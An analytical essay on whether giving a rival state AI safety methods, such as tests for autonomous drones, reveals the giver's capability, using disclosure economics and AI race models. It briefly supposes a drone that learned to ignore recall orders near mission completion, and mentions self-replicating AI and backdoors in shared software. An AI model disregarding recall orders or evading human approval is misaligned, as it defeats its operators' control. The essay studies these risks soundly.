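# What offering AI safety methods to a rival reveals about the giver's capability

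## Why a state might help a rival make its AI safer, and what the help can give away

In safety assistance between rivals, one state gives a competitor methods that make a dangerous technology less likely to fail or escape its owner's control. In military artificial intelligence (AI), for example, a state might have built autonomous armed drones, which can find and strike targets by themselves once a commander has authorized the attack. It might also have developed a test of whether such a drone stays within its orders, using a simulator and a few thousand scripted missions. In each mission, the orders confine the drone to an area, a type of target and a span of time. Then something goes wrong, such as when jamming cuts the radio link, a decoy appears just outside the boundary, or an order to break off arrives late. Software counts the violations. The state might then offer the simulator,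 missions and software to a rival that is building similar drones.

The rival gains a better test. It may also be able to infer roughly what the other side's drones can do, since engineers seldom write thousands of missions for a machine they have no prospect of building. That inference could matter as much as the test.

The giver is the state or developer that offers an assurance method, and the recipient is the rival that receives the offer. An assurance method is any technique for making an AI system safe or showing that it is safe, such as testing, monitoring, training for safe behaviour, fail-safes, or formal proof that software meets a specification. The drone test is one, and so are the checks that AI companies run on a new general-purpose model before releasing it. Such checks are already on the diplomatic agenda. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described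 a new dialogue with China on superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. In Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, he also warns both sides against illusions about their differences on AI. The exchange of best practices would go both ways and cover advanced models in general, so it would be a milder step than giving a rival weapons tests.

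### The case for helping

The giver's motive is self-protection. If the recipient's drone misreads a radar track and fires on one of the giver's patrol ships, sailors die, and the giver's government may have very little time to decide whether the shot was an attack or a malfunction. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter in the 2021 final report of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which advised Congress and the president, describes several ways an unintended war could start. A system may fail to perform as designed, two sides' systems may interact on the battlefield in ways neither side tested, or people or machines may misperceive what the other side is doing. AI also tends to speed up fighting, which leaves less time to de-escalate. The commission concluded that the United States could not assume other countries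 would test their weapons well enough, and it cited the poorly performing unmanned ground vehicles that Russia had sent into combat in Syria.

NSCAI mostly proposed to address this by talking with Russia and China. The United States would explain how an unsafe system could set off an escalation, press the need for rigorous testing, and perhaps agree on rules for encounters between autonomous systems. NSCAI also wanted the government to fund research on features that stop unauthorized people from using or reprogramming an autonomous weapon, and it said the United States could, where appropriate, share these methods with Russia and China. This is narrower than the drone test because it concerns who can use the weapon, not how the weapon behaves in authorized hands.

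NSCAI was not sure that AI offers anything safe to share. Its model was the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon, but in an endnote it doubted that AI has a counterpart. The lock does not increase a warhead's yield, whereas a method that keeps an AI system from escalating by accident may well also make it a better weapon. The commission would therefore have judged each case separately.

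Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) argue in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that a country leading in a technology may give part of it to a rival without asking for anything back, if doing so serves the leader's own interests and is technically feasible. Their example from AI is a technique that reliably lowers the risk of a system copying or improving itself without human approval. They write that a state could share it if it reduces overall global risk and does not reveal commercially sensitive or security-relevant information. A method can reduce risk but still reveal such information, and the state then has to weigh the safety benefit against what it would give away.

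### What cheaper safety is for

Unsafe systems reach the field because making them safer can delay them or reduce their performance. Tests take months, and a drone that waits for a person to confirm each strike reacts more slowly than one that doesn't. The safety-performance trade-off is the performance in the race that a competitor gives up for each unit of safety. The steeper it is, the stronger the pressure to neglect safety. NSCAI described this pressure without using the term, saying that as success in battle comes to depend on AI, states may feel pressed to field new and untested systems, and to prefer designs that react faster and leave less time for human oversight.

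A shared safety method could lead a rival to do testing it would otherwise skip. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer can field its drone in January if it skips all checks, and that each halving of the accident rate takes four months of testing. Two halvings would delay the drone until September, and the developer's generals may well refuse to wait that long. With a shared test package that does the same work in one month per halving, the developer could reach the same level of safety by March. A recipient that would have done no testing at the slower rate may do some at the faster one. The giver hopes for this result, and it does not need the recipient's goodwill as long as the recipient would rather avoid accidents when doing so causes little delay.

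The recipient can also use a safety method to deploy sooner or take on riskier work. A developer that had been willing to wait until September could field the drone six months sooner at the same accident rate, or accept the lower rate and then give the drone harder and more dangerous work. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the US policy research organization, compares safety methods to seatbelts and brakes, which let a driver go faster and more dangerously. It names three ways more trustworthy Chinese AI could hurt the United States. China could become a more formidable competitor, put somewhat safer but still unreliable AI into military roles where a failure might start a crisis, or create the conditions for a catastrophic accident that spreads beyond its borders.

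This is an argument from analogy, and its strength depends on whether distrust of the system was holding the recipient back. If it was, a better test may well lead commanders to deploy the system. If they were about to deploy it anyway, as people who worry about untested systems suppose, the test would mostly prevent accidents. The two fears rest on opposite assumptions about the recipient, and a giver would want to know which is true before offering anything.

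*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) argues that competition between states over military AI does not fit the traditional definition of an arms race. It nonetheless warns that the perception of a race could lead states to cut corners on testing and deploy systems that are prone to accidents. On that account, a state's beliefs about its rival's progress can shorten its testing, as can the real distance between their programmes. An offer of help gives the recipient evidence about the giver's progress.

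### Three places where the recipient can look

A capability signal is anything that lets a rival infer how advanced the giver's systems are, including things the giver reveals unintentionally, such as through a careless file name. A rival can find such signals in the fact that the giver offered an assurance method, in the method's content, and in what the giver left out.

An offer can reveal something before the recipient has read any of the material. A state that proposes to share a test for drone swarms is evidently thinking about swarms. The recipient will ask why the offer comes now. The giver may have a working swarm, may have just had an accident with one, or may have seen intelligence about the recipient's own swarm and want it to be safer. Only some of these explanations imply that the giver's own work is advanced.

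The content of the help gives away more specific information. If the scripted missions in the drone package are set up for two hundred drones that coordinate for six hours without radio contact, a reader will suspect that the giver has, or soon expects to have, drones that can do roughly that. The catalogue of violations may read like a list of things that went wrong in the giver's own trials. Even the computing power that the simulator needs is a clue to its builders' resources.

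A recipient may also study what a test package leaves out, but omissions are hard to interpret. If a package has missions for air and land but none for the sea, the giver may have a secret naval programme or no naval programme at all. NSCAI met the same ambiguity when it assessed Russia and China. The US Department of Defense publishes Directive 3000.09, which sets out how it reviews and tests autonomous weapons. The commission judged that Russia and China likely lacked equivalent procedures for lawful use and human accountability. It added that neither country had published anything like the directive, and that their processes were secret, "if they exist at all".

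A giver cannot hide everything that the content, the omissions and the offer itself reveal. Editing the content does not hide the fact that it made an offer, and each deletion adds an omission that the recipient can notice if it knows what a complete package would look like.

### Learning how, and learning how far

People who object to sharing safety methods often have a different loss in mind. Know-how transfer is the recipient learning how to do something better, as distinct from learning how far ahead the giver is. RAND gives three examples of how it could happen with AI:

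- Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains a model towards answers that people rate highly, works equally well for values that Americans would support and for Communist Party ideology.
- A developer could repurpose a test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks, and train the model to be better at them.
- Mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, has in a few cases inspired more efficient model designs that are no safer than the old ones.

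In each example the recipient ends up with better AI. It need not have learned anything about the giver's position.

Safety help can reveal a lot about the giver's capability even when it transfers little know-how. Suppose the giver sends a one-sentence warning that one of its drones learned to ignore recall orders when it judged that the mission was nearly complete, so the recipient should check its own. The warning contains no code or procedure and would hardly help an engineer build anything, but it reveals that the giver has a drone that can judge how complete a mission is. By contrast, teaching a less advanced recipient a testing method that has been in textbooks for twenty years could transfer a lot of know-how while revealing almost nothing about the giver's latest systems.

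Bucknall and colleagues draw a similar distinction in their list of the risks of cooperating with a rival on AI safety. Cooperation may advance AI capabilities worldwide, advance the rival's in particular, expose sensitive information, or give a hostile partner the chance to do harm, for instance by planting a hidden backdoor in shared software. The capability signal is closest to the third risk, but there they mainly describe exposure of other strategic assets, such as the weak points of a country's digital infrastructure. They don't separately list the risk that a rival will learn how good the giver's AI has become.

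The distinction matters because a remedy for one loss can leave the other untouched. To avoid transferring know-how, the giver can withhold whatever would improve the recipient's systems, or share only what the recipient already knows how to do. RAND suggests something similar, that the United States avoid technical cooperation with China and talk about risk management and incident reporting. That is sensible advice for protecting technical secrets, but an incident report can be a very informative signal, as the warning about recall orders shows. To weaken a signal, the giver has to hide or blur what the method implies about its own systems, and it could do that while sharing a useful test in full.

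The two losses may also last for different lengths of time. RAND considers the objection that China's able researchers will eventually discover most of the same things, so secrecy only delays them. It replies that even a few months' lead could be important if progress speeds up. That reply concerns know-how, whereas a signal can take effect within hours if it persuades a government that it has fallen behind.

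### The question in two parts

The gap, written Δ, is the leader's capability minus the laggard's. If the giver's capability were 9 on some scale and the recipient's were 6, Δ would be 3. Information is private when each competitor knows only its own capability, and public when each knows both. A one-sided offer falls between these cases. The recipient gets some idea of the giver's capability and can estimate Δ, while the giver learns little about the recipient unless the reply reveals something.

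An offer of safety methods gives away the giver's lead only if it changes the recipient's estimate of how large that lead is. The recipient may have known for years that the giver is ahead, and if its estimate already draws on spies, published research and satellite pictures, the offer may not change it much. The offer can raise or lower the estimate, since a clumsy test package might show that the giver is less advanced than the recipient had feared.

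That knowledge could lead either side to take more risk or less. A recipient that finds itself far behind might drop its tests to catch up, or it might decide that the race is lost and see no point in hurrying. The giver may also react, because it knows what it has shown. In some formal models of races, better information about a rival raises the danger.

A state's reasons to help a rival depend partly on two features of the contest. Decisiveness (m) is how reliably a small lead in performance wins the race. At the limit, the better performer always wins, so a few weeks saved on testing can decide the outcome. Enmity (η) is how much worse a competitor considers a rival's safe victory than its own, on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, it doesn't mind who wins as long as nobody causes a disaster, so it has every reason to share its safety methods. At 1, it considers a rival's safe victory no better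 than a disaster, so it gains very little from making the rival safer.

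## How an offer of help becomes evidence of progress

A recipient has some estimate of the giver's progress before any offer arrives. The recipient can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to calculate how much an offer should change that estimate. The result depends on which kinds of giver tend to make offers.

Suppose the recipient's analysts want to know whether the giver has passed a milestone, say a drone swarm that can work together for six hours without radio contact. They put the chance at 30%. They also guess that a giver with such a swarm would offer safety help 60% of the time, and a giver without one 20% of the time. When an offer arrives, Bayes' rule divides the chance of an offer from a giver with a swarm by the chance of an offer from any giver:

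(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.18 / 0.32 ≈ 0.56

The analysts should now put the chance at 56%. If no offer comes, the same calculation gives (0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.8), or about 18%, so the absence of an offer is also evidence about the giver's capability.

How much an offer changes the analysts' belief depends on the ratio between their two guesses. An offer is three times as likely from a giver with a swarm, so it triples the odds, from 3:7 to 9:7. If the analysts had guessed 60% for both kinds of giver, they would have learned nothing from an offer, which is one reason for a giver to choose its disclosure rule in advance. If the guesses were 6% and 2%, an offer would still raise the belief from 30% to 56%, but silence would only lower it to 29%. These lower guesses are probably more realistic, since states seldom offer to help rivals with their weapons.

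Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls one observation more favourable than another if it leads any observer who is not already certain to a higher estimate of some unknown quantity. He proves that this happens exactly when the first observation has the higher likelihood ratio, which is its probability when the quantity is high divided by its probability when the quantity is low. In the example, an offer has a ratio of 3 (0.6 / 0.2) and silence a ratio of 0.5 (0.4 / 0.8), so any recipient that is not already certain should estimate more progress after an offer than after silence.

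The arithmetic is easy, but the 60% and the 20% are guesses about motive, and a recipient can easily get them wrong.

### Why the same offer can point in opposite directions

A giver that is far ahead risks little by helping, because it will still win if the recipient's drones improve a little. A giver that is behind may hope that the recipient will spend months testing instead of building. The giver may instead have been alarmed by an accident with its own swarm. That would mean it has a swarm, but the swarm could be better or worse than the recipient's.

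If the least and most advanced givers make offers more often than those in the middle, two people can draw opposite conclusions from the same offer. The table below shows this with invented numbers for two analysts in the recipient's defence ministry. They agree on how often each kind of giver makes an offer, and differ only in how advanced they thought this giver probably was before it made one.

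| | Giver far behind | About level | Giver far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that such a giver offers help | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| First analyst, before the offer | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| First analyst, after the offer | 19% | 23% | 58% |
| Second analyst, before the offer | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Second analyst, after the offer | 58% | 23% | 19% |

Both analysts applied Bayes' rule correctly, but the first now thinks the giver is probably far ahead, and the second thinks it is probably far behind. Milgrom's definition can't rank the offer against silence here, because the observer's prior beliefs determine which one leads to the higher estimate.

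To choose between the motives, the analysts would need to know more about the giver, such as whether it runs the same test on its own drones. A state that only wants to slow its rival has no need to use the test itself. A package that cuts four months of testing to one is unlikely to be meant as a delay, whereas a demand for two years of trials would fit that motive. If the giver grounded its own swarm shortly before making the offer, alarm becomes a more likely motive. If it has made the same offer to its allies every year for a decade, the offer is probably weak evidence of recent progress.

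The analysts would also want to know what the giver believes about the recipient's progress, since the offer may mostly be a response to it. Much of this information is secret, and a giver that knows which clues the recipient looks for can fake some of them, for instance by grounding a few drones where a satellite will see them.

### When silence becomes revealing

Economists have a stronger result for when the informed side can prove what it knows. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains it with a monopolist who sells apples in closed boxes that hold up to 100. The seller can say as little as he likes about the contents, but he can't lie, because the buyer can count the apples afterwards. If he says that a box holds at least six apples, the buyer should conclude that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would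 have said "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, if the seller says nothing, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty.

The swarm example works the same way if the giver wants to look as capable as possible, perhaps to deter an attack. Suppose the recipient knows that the swarm can fly without radio contact for between zero and ten hours, and thinks every figure equally likely. The giver knows the true figure and can prove it without giving anything up.

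1. If the recipient takes silence to mean the average, five hours, every giver with more than five hours gains by proving it.
2. That leaves only givers with five hours or less among the silent, and their average is two and a half. Now every giver with more than two and a half hours gains by speaking up.
3. The average for silence falls again, to an hour and a quarter, and more givers speak up. This continues until only a giver with nothing to show is content to say nothing.

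This is unravelling, the process by which silence comes to be read as bad news, so that everyone with better news discloses.

Milgrom proves the result for a salesman who may withhold data about his product but may not misreport it. Because the salesman can always reveal everything, he will be vague only if that leaves the buyer with an opinion of the product at least as high as the truth would. But a rational buyer's opinions are right on average, so if they are never too low, they can't be too high either. The salesman's report must therefore in effect reveal everything that matters to the buyer.

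Both economists assume a sender who always gains from a better opinion, as a salesman on commission does. This assumption fits military AI poorly, because a state may want to look strong to deter an attack, or weak so that its rival relaxes. If states wanted to look weak, unravelling would have to work in reverse, with the weakest states proving their weakness and the recipient suspecting the rest of being stronger. But weakness is much harder to prove. A state can prove that its swarm flies for six hours by flying it that long, but it has no comparable way to prove that the swarm can't fly for seven.

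### Where unravelling stops

Even a state that wants to look strong may keep quiet if disclosure would harm it. Dye's *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* calls a firm's information proprietary when disclosing it reduces the present value of the firm's cash flows. *Verrecchia (1983)*, Zhu's set of slides on a model by Verrecchia, says that when disclosure has a cost, managers release news above some threshold and withhold the rest. The threshold falls as the cost falls.

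In the swarm example, suppose a demonstration would help the recipient learn how to jam the swarm, and the giver considers this as bad as losing two hours of reputed flying time. The threshold is then four hours. If a giver at exactly four hours proves its figure, it gets credit for four hours but loses the equivalent of two, which leaves two. It would also get credit for two hours by staying silent, because silent givers range from zero to four hours and average two. Only givers above four hours gain by disclosing. If the harm were equivalent to one hour, the threshold would be two.

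This applies to gifts of safety methods, which may disadvantage the giver in a similar way. It also supports the view that a state that gives such methods away has made good progress, provided that it wants to look strong.

Unravelling also needs claims that the other side can check. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can measure, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. He shows that where quality is hard to verify, a seller can offer a warranty against an easily observed event, such as a car breaking down. Buyers will then suspect any seller who offers less than a full warranty. Rival states have no obvious equivalent, because no court would make a giver pay if its swarm turned out worse than claimed. The recipient can check whether a test package works on its own drones, but it can't learn from this how well the giver's drones perform.

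The recipient may also doubt that the giver has anything to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, uses this doubt to explain why managers hold back even news that would not affect their firms' future earnings. A manager with bad news can keep quiet and pass for one with no news. In a similar example from *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller tests a product, and the test is occasionally inconclusive. The seller announces a good result and stays silent after a bad one, so a buyer who hears nothing can't be sure whether the result was bad or the test was inconclusive.

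Suppose that proof is free again, but half of all givers have not yet flown a long trial and so don't know how long their swarm can last. The recipient would expect an untested swarm to last five hours on average. In equilibrium, it expects about 4.1 hours from a giver that offers no proof, and every giver whose trial fell short of that hides the result. This situation fits military AI well, since a state may not know how good its own system is, and its rival may not know whether the programme exists.

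Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023), in *Disclosing to Informed Traders*, model a stock market where investors have private information, much as a recipient has its own spies. They find that a firm's manager discloses only sufficiently favourable news, whether the obstacle is the cost of disclosing or doubt about what the manager knows.

Milgrom acknowledged that his proof relies on a strong assumption, that the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." He also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the data. In one equilibrium of that version, the salesman reports as many of the most favourable items as the buyer can absorb, and the buyer assumes that everything else is no better than the worst item reported. A recipient given several thousand scripted missions might reason similarly if the giver were trying to impress it.

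People may not reason this way. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which participants played a simple disclosure game. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was withheld unless they got repeated feedback. Governments get very little feedback of this kind. A ministry may see one such offer in a generation and may never learn the facts behind it.

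### Firms that hide a breakthrough from a competitor

A buyer who learns about a product can only decide whether to buy it and how much to buy, but a competitor can change its own plans. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) reviews older economic work on why firms prefer secrecy to patents. That work mostly concerned imitation, since a patent may not stop others from copying an invention profitably (the paper cites Anton and Yao, 2004, among many others). The corresponding concern about safety assistance is know-how transfer. Kim and Poggi leave imitation out of their model and find that a firm may still hide a discovery, because its rival would react to the news.

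In their model, two firms race to develop a product, and the first to finish takes the whole prize. Each can develop it slowly with an old technology, or first do research to find a new technology that makes development faster. Neither can see whether the other has found it. As an invented example, suppose development takes ten months on average with the old technology, while finding the new one takes five months and developing the product with it takes two more.

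Now firm A finds the new technology. If firm B knew this, it would expect A to finish in about two months. B could continue its research and win about 14% of the time, or fall back on the old technology and win about 17% of the time, so it would fall back. If B doesn't know, it continues its research, and A wins about 86% of the time instead of 83%. The news alone would therefore lower A's chance of winning by between two and three percentage points.

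If A patents the discovery, it can sell B a licence, after which both use the new technology and each wins half the time. B will pay up to a third of the prize for the licence, because it raises B's chance of winning from 17% to 50%. Ignoring running costs, A's own half and the fee come to about 83% of the prize. If A hides the discovery, it can expect 86%, as long as the law lets it keep using the technology even if B later finds and patents it. Without that protection, A might have to buy a licence from B, so it would do better to patent first. Kim and Poggi find that firms hide their discoveries when the prize and the protection for earlier users are both large enough, and that in an intermediate range firms would disclose only part of the time.

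The model's useful assumption for gifts of safety methods is that the recipient doesn't know how far the giver has got, learns this from the disclosure, and redirects its work. The result about large prizes is also worrying, because states may think the stakes in military AI are very high. But A's patent gives it exclusive rights and a fee, while a giver of safety methods gets neither. The giver benefits from a lower risk of accidents, which the model doesn't include because its firms can't cause accidents.

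If A gave away the new technology for nothing, its chance of winning would fall from 86% to 50%. If it gave away only a safety test that revealed its discovery but didn't speed up B's work, its chance would fall by two to three percentage points. A giver in that position should therefore worry much more about transferring know-how than about revealing its progress. With other figures, or a recipient that could respond more effectively, revealing progress could do more harm.

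Kim and Poggi describe a 2023 model by Chatterjee and colleagues in which competitors can copy a discovery once a firm discloses it. In that respect disclosure is closer to a gift, but the discloser still gets a fixed payoff, which a giver could not count on. In this model too, high rewards for the final discovery lead firms to withhold earlier findings.

Kim and Poggi's firms already know that the new technology can be found. If a recipient doesn't know this, an offer can push it towards the new technology instead of away from it. Acton, in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*, raises this possibility for laser enrichment, a way of concentrating the uranium used in reactor fuel and nuclear weapons. The United States Enrichment Corporation abandoned the American laser programme in 1999, after 27 years and more than $2 billion. General Electric later acquired the rights to an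 Australian laser process, and its joint venture with Hitachi applied to build a plant. Acton asks whether proof that the process was profitable would inspire other states to develop their own, even if the company kept the technical details secret. He leaves the question open, but he criticizes the US government for not trying to weigh the risks before its nuclear regulator licensed the plant in 2012. An offer of swarm tests could similarly convince a recipient that swarms are worth building, even if it didn't explain how to build one.

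### States that arm in private

States also have a reason for secrecy that firms mostly lack, because they bargain under the threat of war. In a 2008 model by Meirowitz and Sartori, states can arm in private before they bargain. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) summarizes the model as showing that states prefer to keep their capabilities private because this gets them better bargaining outcomes, even when it makes war more likely. The paper also cites a 2000 model by Kydd, in which the states that tend to arm in private are those that others perceive as relatively weak.

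The assumption that a state can gain by keeping its rival unsure of its strength also applies here. Offering safety methods reduces that uncertainty, so a state that cares mainly about its bargaining position will seldom do it. This is a reason to expect rates of offering closer to 6% and 2% than to 60% and 20%. It also suggests that a state that makes an offer either believes the offer reveals little or has a strong reason to make it anyway.

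Other parts of the model fit less well. It belongs to a literature on states that build up more of the weapons they already have and then bargain over how to divide something. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that a race for a powerful new technology is different, because the winner may gain a sudden and very large advantage that leaves little to divide. Their own model adds the risk of a disaster that harms every state, and in it the effect of known capabilities on safety depends partly on decisiveness. This shared risk is the main reason to offer a rival safety methods, and a model in which war is the only danger leaves it out.

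The timing that an offer reveals could also be dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a 2016 model by Bas and Coe in which a strong state gets an imprecise signal of how close a weaker one is to acquiring a new weapon. In the model, the estimated time to completion predicts preventive war better than the existence of the programme does. A giver that wants to agree on swarm tests before the spring has hinted at when its own swarm will be ready. If the giver is a weaker state that is catching up, the recipient may see a reason to attack before the swarm is ready.

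## What race models predict when capabilities become known

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models teams racing to develop AI at the risk of a disaster that would harm them all. It compares how much risk the teams take when they know each other's capabilities with how much they take when they don't, and finds that knowing more about each other can lead them to take more risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues generalized the model in 2023 and found that this effect depends largely on how decisive the race is.

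### The set-up

Two states compete to build a powerful military technology. Each has a capability x that is fixed during the race and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to µ. Each then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Each unit of safety lowers performance by one unit, so a state's performance is k = x − s. A state with a capability of 1.2 that chooses a safety level of 0.6 performs at 0.6. A less capable rival at 0.9 can get ahead by choosing a safety level of 0.2, which gives it a performance of 0.7.

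The chance that state 1 wins depends on both performances and on decisiveness, m:

e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

If m is 0, each side has a 50% chance of winning. With a lead of 0.1, as in the example, the better performer wins 62% of the time if m is 5 and 99% of the time if m is 50. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the limit as m approaches infinity, where the better performer always wins.

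The winner then deploys its system. With probability s the system works, and with probability 1 − s it causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to both states. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − η to the loser, where η is enmity. If η is 0.9, a state values its rival's safe victory at 0.1, only slightly more than a disaster.

The upper limit µ measures how much capability matters compared with safety. Complete safety always lowers performance by one unit. If µ is 0.5, a state can gain more by dropping its precautions than by moving from the bottom of the capability range to the top. If µ is 10, cutting safety seldom changes who wins.

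Both papers look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which neither state could do better by changing only its own.

### When both states know the gap

Suppose that both capabilities are public and that the better performer always wins. The leader chooses a safety level of s. To overtake it, the laggard has to make up the gap, Δ, so it must choose a safety level slightly below s − Δ. Overtaking is then worth about s − Δ to the laggard, since that is the chance that its own system works. Losing is worth (1 − η)s, the chance that the leader's system works multiplied by what the leader's safe victory is worth to the laggard. The laggard is indifferent between the two when

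s − Δ = (1 − η)s, which gives s = Δ/η.

The leader chooses a safety level of Δ/η, or complete safety if Δ/η is more than 1, which the papers write as min(1, Δ/η). This is the most safety it can choose without letting the laggard gain by overtaking, and choosing less would add risk in a race it was already winning.

When η is 0.9, a leader with capability 1.2 facing a laggard with capability 1.1 can maintain a safety level of only 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, so the risk of disaster is 89%. If the laggard's capability is 0.2, the gap is 1.0, which is more than η, so the leader can be completely safe and still win.

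The laggard also gives up safety in a close race, even though it loses. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that in this limit it chooses (1 − η) times the leader's safety level, about 0.01 in the close race above. With so little safety, its performance just matches the leader's, and this pressure keeps the leader from taking more precautions.

### When each state knows only its own capability

A state that doesn't know its rival's capability has to choose a safety level based on its own. Suppose a state with capability x cuts its safety level slightly. It would then beat some rivals that are slightly more capable. Those rivals have chosen about the same safety level s, so winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − η)s, or ηs. But the state would also run more risk in the races it would have won anyway, which happen with probability x/µ.

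At the best level of safety, the gain and the loss are equal, so ηs = x(1 − s′), where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. The term s′ appears because a state that cuts its safety passes more rivals if their performances are close together. The solution is s = x/(1 + η), again with a maximum of 1. The more capable state always wins, and more capable states are safer.

With η at 0.9, a leader with a capability of 1.2 chooses a safety level of 1.2/1.9, or 0.63, and runs a 37% risk of disaster whatever its rival's capability. If both states learned the capability gap before choosing, the risk would rise to 89% against a laggard at 1.1 and fall to zero against a laggard at 0.2.

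Knowing the gap makes the leader safer when Δ/η is larger than x/(1 + η), which happens when the laggard's capability is below x/(1 + η). At an enmity of 0.9, that threshold is about 53% of the leader's capability, so a leader at 1.2 becomes safer only if the laggard is below 0.63. This is a demanding condition for rivals that are roughly level. It applies to leaders below 1 + η, which is 1.9 at this enmity. A leader above 1.9 is already completely safe when capabilities are private, so learning the gap cannot make it safer, and learning that its rival is close can make it less safe.

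### Average risk and the crossover

Negotiators who write a disclosure rule before anyone knows who will be ahead would care about the average risk over all possible pairs of capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues calculate this average for public information, private information, and a third case in which no state knows even its own capability. They thought the third case came close to AI research at the time, because organizations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. In this case, each state in a two-state race chooses a safety level of µ/(2η), up to a maximum of 1.

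The table gives the average risk of disaster for two states with an enmity of 0.9, if the better performer always wins.

| Capability range (µ) | Nobody knows any capability | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 44% | 65% | 63% |
| 1.44 | 20% | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| 2.00 | 0% | 30% | 38% |
| 5.00 | 0% | 5% | 17% |

Here, the race is always safest when states don't know their own capability. A state that doesn't know whether it is strong or weak already has an even chance of winning, and cutting corners would endanger all of those wins. But an offer of safety methods probably can't make a state forget what it knows about itself, so the useful comparison for a giver is between private and public information.

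These two are equal at µ = 1.44. To derive the crossover, write t for 1 − η/µ. When µ lies between η and 1 + η, the average risks are

- private: 1 − 2µ / (3(1 + η))
- public: 1 − µ(1 − t³) / (3η)

Setting them equal gives t³ = (1 − η)/(1 + η), and therefore

µ = η / (1 − ((1 − η)/(1 + η))^(1/3)).

At an enmity of 0.9 this is 1.44. Above it, public information is more dangerous.

For enmity below about 0.62, the crossover lies above 1 + η. In that region, the most capable states are completely safe under private information, and the formula for the crossover becomes µ = ((1 + η)² + η²)/(3η). With η at 0.5, the crossover is 1.67. Openness is safer over a wider range of µ when the rivals mind losing to each other less.

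Emery-Xu and colleagues give a condition that matches this last formula, except that (1 + η) is cubed instead of squared. The cube appears in both the August 2023 draft and the journal version. At an enmity of 0.9, it would put the crossover at 2.84, but a chart in the draft marks the two regimes as equal at 1.44, in line with the derivation above. The cube is probably a misprint, and it doesn't affect the argument they base on the condition.

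That argument, which Armstrong and colleagues had also made, explains why public information is worse when µ is large. Danger arises under public information when the two states are close in capability, and under private information when the winner has low capability, which means the loser does too. If µ doubles, the chance of a close race roughly halves, but the chance that both states have low capability falls to about a quarter.

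Extra competitors usually increase the danger. With a third state at the same level of enmity and µ still at 1.44, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give an average risk of about 61% under both private and public information.

### How luck changes the ranking

All these figures are based on the assumption that the better performer always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption. In their simulation with µ at 1.44 and η at 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information when decisiveness is above about 6. Private information is more dangerous at lower values, except near 0, where both states choose complete safety whatever they know.

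The reason is clearest when two states know they are exactly level. Each has an even chance of winning. A small cut in safety raises that chance at a rate of m/4, and winning instead of losing is worth ηs. The cut also adds risk in the half of cases that the state would have won anyway. The two effects balance when ηs × m/4 = 1/2, so each state chooses a safety level of 2/(mη), or complete safety if that is more than 1. With enmity (η) at 0.9, the risk of disaster is 89% if m is 20, 78% if m is 10 and 56% if m is 5. If m is below about 2.2, there is no risk, because cutting safety would raise the chance of winning too little to justify the added danger.

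Under private information, states raise their safety more slowly as decisiveness falls and luck becomes more important. A state doesn't know whether its rival is near, and on average the gap between winner and loser is fairly wide. A little extra performance seldom changes the result of a race with a wide gap, whether decisiveness is very high or somewhat lower, so states have less reason to become safer as it falls. Luck also lets weak states win more often, and under private information weak states take the most risk.

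Luck makes wide gaps less reassuring under public information too. Solving the model's equations for a decisiveness of 5 and an enmity of 0.9 gives a 55% risk at a gap of 0.1, instead of the 89% in the limit, but about a 10% risk at a gap of 1.0, instead of zero. At the wider gap, the leader is completely safe, but the laggard chooses a safety level of about 0.34 and has a 16% chance of winning. A giver that reveals a large lead therefore can't count on the recipient giving up if the recipient believes it could still win by luck.

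Nobody can measure m directly in a real race. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest looking at how certain the competitors are about the path ahead, using the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the range had narrowed so much that the United States could forecast fairly accurately when it would have a bomb. Secrecy and spending rose, and in 1945 the project went ahead with its first test although the physicist Edward Teller still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. The war also explains much of this, so the example is only weak evidence about decisiveness.

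They also expect m to be high when a new technology is a variation on an existing one, as may be true of many improvements to military drones. But they expect enmity to be low in such cases, because losing a race for the next fighter jet or tank harms a state relatively little. Public information does the most harm when a small lead is decisive and defeat is also very damaging. A race to finish a transformative system that both sides already know how to build would meet both conditions.

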